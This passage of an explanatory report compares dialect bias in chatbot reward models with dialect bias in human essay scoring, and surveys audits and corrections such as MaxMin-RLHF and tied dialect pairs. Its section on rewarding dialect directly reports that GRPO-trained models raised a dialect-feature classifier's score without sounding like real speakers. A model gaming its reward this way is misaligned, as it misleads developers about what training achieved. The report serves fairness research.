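Wang and colleagues told annotators to ignore small grammatical errors and typos unless the replies otherwise looked equal or the errors badly affected readability, but gave no instructions about dialect. Annotators could tick a box for "awkward phrasing", and someone unfamiliar with AAE might tick it for a sentence that follows AAE grammar. Another box was for changes of style from earlier in the conversation. An annotator could tick it for an AAE reply that followed several standard English ones, or for a standard English reply to a user who had been writing in AAE.

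These instructions give an annotator much less reason to penalise dialect than Georgia's rubric gave its raters, who could fail an essay for several serious grammatical errors. If an annotator followed them, a few AAE features would change the choice only when two responses were otherwise close.

Choices between nearly equal replies still matter, because the reward model does not learn that grammar was only a tie-breaker. If annotators choose the standard reply in 95% of pairs with equal content, the reward model learns a difference in reward of about 2.9, by the formula in the earlier section on annotators. An accuracy advantage that led 95% of annotators to choose the more accurate reply would produce the same difference. If the model adds the two effects, an AAE reply with a smaller accuracy advantage will lose to a less accurate standard one.

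The annotation process in *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, also lets annotators settle ties by personal taste. Annotators first score replies against written criteria, then compare replies with the same score on "overall user preference without detailed scoring criteria".

Clearer instructions can change how people judge. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a rubric that required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with details that "clearly support the argument". Test developers replaced this with a requirement for one concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement between raters by up to 30%. Adding a sentence about dialect to annotators' instructions could therefore plausibly affect their choices, although agreement can also rise because more people apply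 the same unfair penalty.

### Should standard English count?

Many writing tests measure standard English on purpose. Smarter Balanced, whose tests California and other American states use, scores essays on evidence, organisation and conventions. Conventions include grammar, spelling and punctuation, so a pupil can lose marks for using AAE grammar.

Supporters of this approach argue that schools have a duty to teach standard English because universities and employers expect it. If a test did not assess it, teachers might not find out which pupils needed help. Charles Nash made a similar argument for Georgia's exam. A separate score for conventions also lets pupils see why they lost marks, and it gives raters less reason to lower the score for ideas.

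Opponents reply that a pupil who grows up speaking something close to standard English already knows most of the rules, while an AAE speaker has to learn a second set. They also doubt that employers' expectations justify the test, because those expectations may be prejudiced and schools help reinforce them by marking AAE down. In 1974, the same year as the dispute over Georgia's pass rates, the main American association of college writing teachers adopted a resolution affirming students' right to their own varieties of language.

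Some critics go further and argue that dialect and race cannot be judged separately. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* cites the education scholar April Baker-Bell, who calls AAE "Black Language", and researchers who argue that assumptions about Black speakers' competence and status shape how people hear it. On this view, equal scores for AAE and standard texts would not be enough if schools and developers kept treating standard English as the better variety.

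The two sides could still agree about some deductions. Someone who thinks standard English should count can object when a rater lowers the mark for ideas because of grammar, or when raters treat AAE features more harshly than a learner's mistakes, as Georgia's raters did.

Preference annotators usually have much less reason to reward standard English in a chatbot's reply than essay raters have in an essay. Someone who asks how to reset a router needs the right steps in an order they can follow, and AAE grammar doesn't make the steps wrong. Dialect can matter more for other requests. A user who wants a cover letter probably expects standard English, while a novelist who wants dialogue for a character from Atlanta may need AAE. Users' preferences also matter, and the AAE speakers in Basoah and colleagues' quiz experiment preferred the standard-English assistant.

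This difference makes the essay studies weaker evidence of what annotators will do, because some raters were only applying their rubric. It also makes a dialect penalty harder to defend if annotators apply one anyway, since a deduction that is legitimate under a rubric's "conventions" criterion is usually irrelevant to whether a reply helped.

### One mark or a choice between two

A forced choice can magnify a small preference. Suppose a rater thinks AAE features make an essay 0.2 marks worse. Because raters on most tests give only whole marks, that opinion would change the mark of about one essay in five. An annotator with an equally slight but consistent preference would choose the reply in standard English in every pair with equal content. Nvidia's annotators could record that a reply was only "slightly better", but the basic Bradley-Terry loss treats a slight preference the same as a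 strong one.

The side-by-side study offers some evidence that comparison makes dialect bias worse, at least when language models are the judges. The study used 2,019 AAE tweets, each paired with a human-written standard English version. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and incoherence. They rated each tweet alone and then the two versions together.

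One tweet in standard English began "He is upstairs right now", and its AAE version began "He up stairs right now". A model that rated the two together gave both a 3 for intelligence, but it scored the standard version 2 for incoherence and the AAE version 5.

The effect was clearest in DeepSeek-V3, whose effect sizes were 52% larger on average when it rated both tweets side by side. In those ratings, standard tweets averaged 3.31 for articulation, compared with 1.83 for AAE tweets.

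The amplification was not universal:

- Other versions of Llama did not consistently show it when the prompt left the dialects unnamed.
- DeepSeek-V3 rated the two dialects almost equally on determination even when it saw them together, at 3.03 for standard tweets and 3.00 for AAE.
- The gap grew for most traits but not all of them in an OpenAI model that the researchers call GPT-4.0-mini. Its average for incoherence was higher for the standard tweets (2.80) than for the AAE ones (2.22). This contradicts the researchers' own description of the results, so it may be a mistake in their table.

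The two conditions differed in more than the number of tweets. In the paired prompt, the researchers labelled the answers "Person 1" and "Person 2", which may have led the models to judge the speakers instead of the text. The main Llama model refused about 40% of the single-tweet prompts but only 11% of the paired ones, so its two sets of ratings may cover different tweets.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied the same question without dialect, using 319 pairs in which the worse reply looked better on the surface. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 36% of the time when it compared the replies and 52% of the time when it scored them separately. The gap was much smaller for the stronger GPT-4o, at 86% and 88%. Comparison helped on ordinary pairs, where GPT-4o agreed with human judges 69% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring separately.

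Jeong and colleagues also read the models' explanations for 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described what was wrong with the reply it chose. A model judge could make a similar mistake with dialect by identifying an AAE reply as the better answer to the question and still choosing the more polished one.

The form of judgement therefore probably strengthens the inference, especially when developers use a language model as the annotator. But neither study tested people, and the side-by-side study measured stereotypes about tweets rather than preferences between replies.

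### Whose text it is, and who bears the harm

A preference annotator judges a machine's writing rather than a student's, so some likely reasons for penalizing dialect don't apply, such as wanting to prepare the writer for strict employers. An annotator could still reject a reply in African American English (AAE), but perhaps because it sounds like mimicry.

The analogy is also weakest here because annotators have few chances to react to dialect. The replies in Nvidia's data came from 17 language models, which would rarely write AAE unless a user asked for it. Dialect is more likely to appear in the prompt, which both replies share. Annotators' choices then mostly reflect which reply served the user better, so they are little evidence of how annotators would judge a reply in AAE. A reward model might still score AAE replies low, but it would probably have to inherit that tendency from its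 pretrained model or learn it from annotators' choices about other nonstandard grammar.

Bias in a reward model is also harder to challenge. A student can see an unfair mark and may be able to ask for another reading, but dialect speakers who use a chatbot never see the reward model's scores, so they cannot appeal them.

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, studied how two early chatbot models treated such users. They collected informal messages in ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, AAE, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. They first checked what share of each variety's distinctive features GPT-3.5 kept in its replies. It kept 78% for standard American English, 72% for standard British, 16% for Indian English and 3% for AAE. The British figure is high largely because most of the features that survived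 are also normal in American English.

Native speakers of each variety then rated replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight scored as follows on average:

| Quality | Difference from replies to standard varieties |
|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% worse |
| Stereotyping | 19% worse |
| Condescension | 15% worse |
| Understanding of the message | 9% worse |
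| Naturalness | 8% worse |
| Respect | 10% better |

AAE was a partial exception. Its speakers did not find the replies more stereotyping than speakers of the standard varieties did, and replies to AAE were among the least demeaning of the eight. But AAE speakers did find the replies more condescending and less natural.

Asking the models to imitate the user's style did not solve the problem. GPT-3.5's replies showed more stereotyping and less understanding. GPT-4's imitations showed more understanding than GPT-3.5's, but speakers rated them 18% worse for stereotyping. One AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing AAE.

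These models are now several generations old, and the comparison between varieties was inexact. The messages came from different sources, including tweets, private letters and Reddit posts. Speakers rated only replies to their own variety, so the groups may have used the scales differently. Fleisig and colleagues also did not test a reward model. A reward model's penalty on dialect replies could help explain why the chatbots' replies kept so few AAE features, but not why a chatbot misread a message or talked down to its writer.

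Essay research has no real counterpart to that second kind of harm, because a scorer doesn't hold a conversation with the student. Many AAE speakers may not mind if a chatbot answers in standard English, but few will be happy if it misunderstands them. An analogy based on marks taken off AAE text therefore draws attention to the less serious problem.

### Checking the judgement

If a student disputes a mark, experts can reread the essay and apply the rubric. *The Quest for Consistency*, by the test-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, recommends pre-marked essays as the best check on a rater's accuracy. The California Department of Education's *Smarter Balanced Summative Assessments 2024–25 Technical Report* (2026) includes a qualification standard for raters' agreement with "correct scores".

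Some parts of a preference also have a correct answer, such as a date in a reply, which an expert can check. But when two accurate replies differ in style, two annotators can disagree without either being mistaken, so developers often rely on agreement between annotators instead.

For each comparison, Nvidia's researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most closely. They discarded the comparison if those three differed by more than two points on the preference scale, and they left ties out of reward-model training. The remaining annotations had a weighted kappa of 0.89, which is high partly because the researchers had already removed much of the disagreement.

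Filtering like this removes careless annotations, but it can also remove a minority's consistent view. In the earlier example of a pool with a 90% majority, annotators chose the standard reply over an equivalent AAE reply 66% of the time. The table shows what would happen under Wang and colleagues' rules if all the annotators held their preferences equally strongly.

| Annotators per comparison | Share of usable comparisons won by the standard reply | Learned reward difference |
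|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 66% | 0.66 |
| Five | 78% | 1.27 |
| Three | 88% | 1.99 |

If training uses only comparisons on which all three annotators agree, the learned difference triples. The filtered data would look more reliable, but the reward model would be more biased against AAE than the annotators were.

Expert marks don't fully protect essays from dialect bias either. If the experts who mark the sample essays take half a mark off for AAE, a new rater who doesn't will look inaccurate and may fail the qualifying test. Georgia's raters had to keep their marks close to those on control essays and still marked AAE down. ETS recommends choosing sample essays from a wide range of test takers and recruiting a diverse group of raters, which gives experts a better chance of noticing a penalty they share. But *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) noted that researchers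 knew little about what goes on in a rater's mind, so a rater who passes every check may still be reacting to dialect.

Essay scoring still has the advantage of a rubric, because a critic can cite its wording to argue that a rater had no grounds for a deduction. Preference judgments are harder to challenge this way, since an annotator who simply liked the other reply better has not broken any rule.

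### Similarities and differences

| | Essay raters | Preference annotators | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the scores | Human judgements of English text | Human judgements, or a language model's | Supports it |
| Preparation | Training, qualifying tests and monitoring | Varies, often with less public detail | Unclear, since training can pass on a penalty |
| Instructions on grammar | Often part of the rubric | A tie-breaker in Nvidia's guidelines | Weakens it, except in close calls |
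| Relevance of standard English | Disputed, but often part of the construct | Depends on the request, usually low | Weakens the prediction, but makes any penalty harder to defend |
| Form of judgement | One mark | Usually a choice between two replies | Probably strengthens it |
| Text | A student's essay, sometimes with dialect | A model's reply, rarely in dialect | Weakens it considerably |
| Person harmed | The student who wrote the essay | Later users of the chatbot | Changes which harms matter most |
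| Independent check | Experts can mark the essay again | No agreed answer on matters of taste | Strengthens it, though experts may share the bias |

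## How can dialect bias in a reward model be measured and reduced?

The most direct way to measure dialect bias is to score replies to the same prompt that have the same meaning but are written in different dialects, then compare the scores with the choices of people who speak the dialect and people who don't. How to reduce the bias depends on its cause. For example, giving a minority of annotators more influence won't remove a bias that came from the pretrained model. Researchers have tested most corrections with simulated annotators or dialect text generated by software, so there is little evidence that these corrections would help real dialect speakers.

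### An audit, step by step

Mire and colleagues suggested collecting pairs written by AAE speakers in the usual format of a prompt with replies. An audit could use such pairs as follows:

1. People fluent in both varieties write a good reply and a worse one to each prompt, then rewrite both in the other variety. They start from AAE for half of the prompts and from standard English for the rest, so that any damage from rewriting affects both equally.
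2. AAE speakers and other people separately judge whether the two versions mean the same thing, which reply is better, and which version they would rather receive.
3. The auditor scores all four replies with the same prompt.
4. The auditor reports accuracy and the score gap between dialects separately for each kind of task.
5. The auditor compares both results with limits chosen before anyone saw the scores.

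Step 2 needs human judgements because rewriting can change which reply is better. Mire and colleagues had to assume that rewriting did not change this. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audited six language models and found that sentiment labels differed between the AAE and standard versions of a text in 15% to 53% of pairs. Some of those differences could reflect real changes in meaning, so the study used a measure designed to separate model bias from translation errors.

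Accuracy and score gaps need separate reporting because a reward model can do well on one and badly on the other. In this invented example, two reward models give the same scores to the standard replies but different scores to the AAE ones:

| | Good reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, both models | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| AAE, first model | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| AAE, second model | 1.3 | 1.7 |

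The first model ranks the replies correctly within each dialect, so its accuracy looks perfect. But it takes 1.2 points off for AAE, so it scores the good AAE reply below the worse standard English reply. The second model has no average gap between dialects, but it scores the worse AAE reply above the good one.

A score gap is not necessarily an error, since AAE speakers sometimes prefer standard English from a chatbot. Suppose 60% of AAE speakers and 75% of other people choose the standard version. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates imply reward gaps of 0.41 and 1.10. A reward model with a gap of 1.10 has probably learned the second group's preference, while a gap of 2 would be larger than either group's choices justify. The auditor should first check that the model's predicted win rates match people's choices on ordinary pairs.

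A single average across tasks can also hide opposite biases. Yang found that every reward model tested favoured different dialects on different kinds of task. A gap of 0.4 in favour of standard English on maths and 0.4 in favour of AAE on logic would average to zero.

### Choosing a limit

Essay scoring has a widely used limit for subgroups. As Loukina and colleagues explain, a framework published by Williamson, Xi and Breyer in 2012 treats a standardised difference of more than 0.1 in either direction as a reason to investigate. RSMTool now calculates the difference by averaging this quantity over a group's essays:

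(M − mean of M) / SD of M − (H − mean of H) / SD of H

M is the machine's mark and H the human one, and the means and standard deviations (SD) come from the whole test sample.

This limit would need to be adapted for reward models. The formula requires a human score for every essay, but most preference data contain only choices between responses. The formula also divides by the spread of scores across the whole sample. For a reward model, that spread includes differences between prompts that training leaves arbitrary, so a model could pass just because its average reward varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

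A small gap can also matter more in a reward model than in an essay scorer. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations would change few essay marks. But if a language model starts out writing equal numbers of standard and AAE replies, a reward gap of 0.1 could raise the share of standard replies to 73%. This assumes the same weak penalty for moving away from the original model as in the earlier example (λ = 0.1).

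The essay limit also fails to separate bias from inaccuracy. Loukina and colleagues showed in a simulation that an imperfect scorer with no information about anyone's language can exceed the limit when groups differ in ability.

Casabianca and colleagues show how developers might set a better limit. The accuracy statistic they were studying had no accepted threshold, so they deliberately made the machine's marks for one writing question less accurate and checked how much students' final scores changed. Developers could similarly add penalties of different sizes to a reward model's scores for AAE replies, train a language model with each version, and find the smallest penalty that noticeably changes the finished chatbot.

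The audit must also include enough pairs for a pass to be good evidence that any dialect penalty is small. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 1, about 1,500 independent pairs would give a 95% margin of error of 0.05. A measured gap below 0.05 would be good evidence that the true gap is below 0.1. A much smaller audit might show no significant gap even if the penalty were large.

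### Changing only the annotators

An audit can find a penalty without showing whether the annotators caused it. The experiment outlined earlier would test this by training one reward model on AAE speakers' choices and another on other annotators' choices. Both groups should get the same instructions and be similar in age, education and region, because differences in any of these could affect the result.

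In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated version, though not about dialect. They used GPT-4 to play annotators from two groups with different preferences and varied the ratio between the groups. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
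| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When majority examples outnumbered minority examples 2:1 in the training data, the reward model was already slightly worse than guessing for the minority. A developer could easily miss this kind of failure with an ordinary accuracy check. If a model trained on a 10:1 mix were tested on the same mix, its overall accuracy would be 68.9%, almost the same as the 68.6% for the model trained on equal groups.

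An experiment with real AAE speakers would need an extra control. Overriding a pretrained model's preferences can take many comparisons, so with only a few thousand dialect pairs, the two reward models might behave alike because training had changed neither of them much. Researchers could check for this by training a third model on artificial choices that always favour the AAE version. If that model still penalised AAE, the experiment would have too little data to show whether the annotators mattered.

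### Training for the worst-off group

To protect minorities, Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward model for each group of annotators. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, finds the groups from the choices themselves:

1. Start with two or more reward models.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.
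4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
5. Train the language model, at each update improving its replies for the group with the lowest average reward.

The language model is trained to maximise

(lowest average reward of any group) − λ × (distance from the original language model)

With 60 simulated annotators, the method sorted them all into the correct groups after four rounds. For each of three pairs of groups, the researchers then trained Tulu 2, an open language model, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the trained model's replies beat the original's by each group's standard. With a single reward model and a 10:1 mix of majority to minority data, the win rate by the minority's standard was 45% to 46%. With MaxMin-RLHF it was 56% to 60%, and the win rate by the majority's standard was no lower.

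That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group. Compared with a single reward model that also learned from equal groups, it improved the second group's win rate by only 2 to 8 points. The test used 50 prompts, so differences that small could be due to chance.

Dialect bias might be harder to reduce than the disagreements in these simulations. The method groups annotators by whatever divides them most, which could be a preference for short replies rather than dialect. Developers could group annotators by dialect instead, but they would have to collect that information, and speakers of African American English do not all have the same preferences.

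Developers may also struggle to tell which group is worst off, because Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. One group's scores can be higher overall without that group being better off. Developers could set each group's average reward for the original language model's replies to zero, but a different choice of zero might lead the method to help a different group.

A later paper, *MPO* (2025), relates MaxMin-RLHF to a simpler method that sums the groups' rewards using weights the developer chooses. MaxMin-RLHF in effect puts all the weight on the worst-off group. *MPO* argues that both methods have practical limitations and proposes combining preferences after training instead.

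### Scores that allow for disagreement

A reward model can also predict a range of values for each reply, as *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al.) proposes. Suppose 90% of people value one reply at 1 and the rest value it at −3, while everyone values a second reply at 0.4. The first reply has the higher average, 0.6, but a cautious developer might prefer the second because nobody strongly dislikes it.

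This approach needs no group labels, but it doesn't necessarily favour dialect speakers. If most annotators strongly dislike AAE replies, a cautious developer would avoid those too. Pooled choices also can't show whether a 66–34 split comes from two groups with firm preferences or from individuals who are unsure. Repeated judgements from the same people would help distinguish the two.

A personalised reward model instead takes information about the user as input, so it can give the same AAE reply a high score for one person and a low score for another. This fits evidence that AAE speakers want different things in different settings. But a system that infers a user's dialect may in effect be inferring their race. Mire and colleagues warn that better handling of AAE could make surveillance easier, and Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, warn that people could misuse dialect-sensitive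 models to infer someone's identity. Letting users choose the variety would avoid this inference, although many people never change a default.

### Adding dialect to the training data

If dialect bias arises because dialect is rare in the preference data, developers could add more of it. They could translate both replies in an existing pair into AAE and keep the original choice, which would teach the reward model to judge quality in AAE. To remove a preference for standard English, they could instead pair the standard English and AAE versions of one reply and label them a tie.

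A tie counts as half a vote for each version, so the loss on a tied pair is lowest when the two rewards are equal. Adding ties shrinks the reward gap learned from annotators' choices but doesn't eliminate it. If annotators chose the standard version in 66% of 1,000 pairs with equal content, adding 1,000 ties would reduce the learned reward gap from 0.66 to 0.32. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 5,400 ties.

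*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* fine-tunes a language model that judges text to give both dialect versions of a tweet the same scores for traits such as intelligence. CL-MEP similarly moves essays with equal marks closer together. Equal scores are a sensible target for intelligence, but a reward model that always scored the two dialects equally could not favor the dialect a request calls for.

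### Rewarding dialect directly

Painter and colleagues tested a more aggressive approach on Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They first trained a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on about 20 million tokens of text from 18 varieties of English. They then used *Multi-VALUE*'s rules to translate preferred replies from an existing preference data set, producing 11,800 to 18,400 pairs for each variety. After fine-tuning the models on the dialect replies, they compared three ways of training them further.

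The first was DPO, with the dialect version always labelled as better than the standard original. The other two, GRPO and GSPO, are reinforcement-learning methods that generate several replies to a prompt and favour those with above-average rewards. Their reward was

0.8 × (dialect features) + 0.1 × (first measure of meaning) + 0.1 × (second measure of meaning)

The first term came from a classifier that detected features linguists had recorded in each variety, such as "me" for "my". The other terms measured how well a reply kept the meaning of a reference answer.

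Two people familiar with each variety compared replies from the Llama model. The table shows how often they found the first option more dialectal, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect fine-tuning, against an ordinary chatbot | 48% | 84% | 87% |
| GRPO for one variety, against GRPO for all three | 34% | 71% | 85% |
| GRPO for one variety, against dialect fine-tuning alone | 46% | 55% | 38% |

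Dialect fine-tuning had a clear effect for Indian and Northern British English, but adding GRPO did not make the replies consistently more dialectal. The classifier found the most dialect features in GRPO's replies, but Painter and colleagues report that human judges chose GRPO least often as the most dialectal of the three methods. The judges most often chose DPO for Indian and Northern British English and GSPO for Australian English. The exact percentages are uncertain because each variety had only two judges, and there was little agreement about Australian English.

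The GRPO result suggests that rewarding a count of dialect features can teach a model to score well on the classifier without sounding like a speaker of the dialect. One reply meant to be Northern British described advice that helps people "align with me core values". Some speakers say "me" for "my", but few would write it in such a formal phrase. Painter and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based translation may introduce stereotypes. They asked judges which reply was more dialectal, not which they would rather receive, so the study doesn't show that speakers would welcome any of these chatbots.

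Training for one dialect may also make a model worse at another. When Painter and colleagues applied DPO after dialect fine-tuning, Qwen's accuracy on a language-understanding test translated into AAE fell by 2.5 to 5.9 points, depending on the target variety. Gemma's accuracy also fell for all three varieties, while Llama's rose.

### Matching the correction to the cause

If the bias comes from the pretrained model, separate rewards for each group may not help, because every group's reward model would start with the same bias. Developers could instead switch to another pretrained model, collect much more preference data, or try activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it runs, without retraining it. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, steering shifted language models' dialect preferences more than prompting or a common form of fine-tuning did.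 However, it has not yet been shown to work on reward models, and steering too strongly could create a bias in favour of AAE.

| Correction | Cause it can address | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Groups of annotators disagree | Developers can compare different groups' rewards |
| Range of values for each reply | Annotators disagree | Disagreement reflects real preferences, not carelessness |
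| Personalised rewards | Users want different things | The system knows what each user wants |
| More dialect pairs | Dialect is rare in the data | The dialect is natural and the choices are still correct |
| Ties between dialect versions | Shared dislike, or a bias from pretraining | Dialect does not affect the quality of the reply |
| Different pretrained model, or steering | Bias from pretraining | The new model or adjustment does not bring its own bias |

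Any of these corrections could reduce average accuracy. Madnani and colleagues note that bias corrections in machine learning often do, and that the right balance depends on the stakes. In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation, replacing a 10:1 majority-to-minority mix with equal groups lowered accuracy by 4.8 points for the majority and raised it by 28.4 points for the minority. In a population with a 10:1 split, average accuracy would still fall from 68.9% to 67.1%. A developer who chose between the two reward models on average accuracy alone would pick the one from the 10:1 mix, which was less accurate than guessing for the minority.
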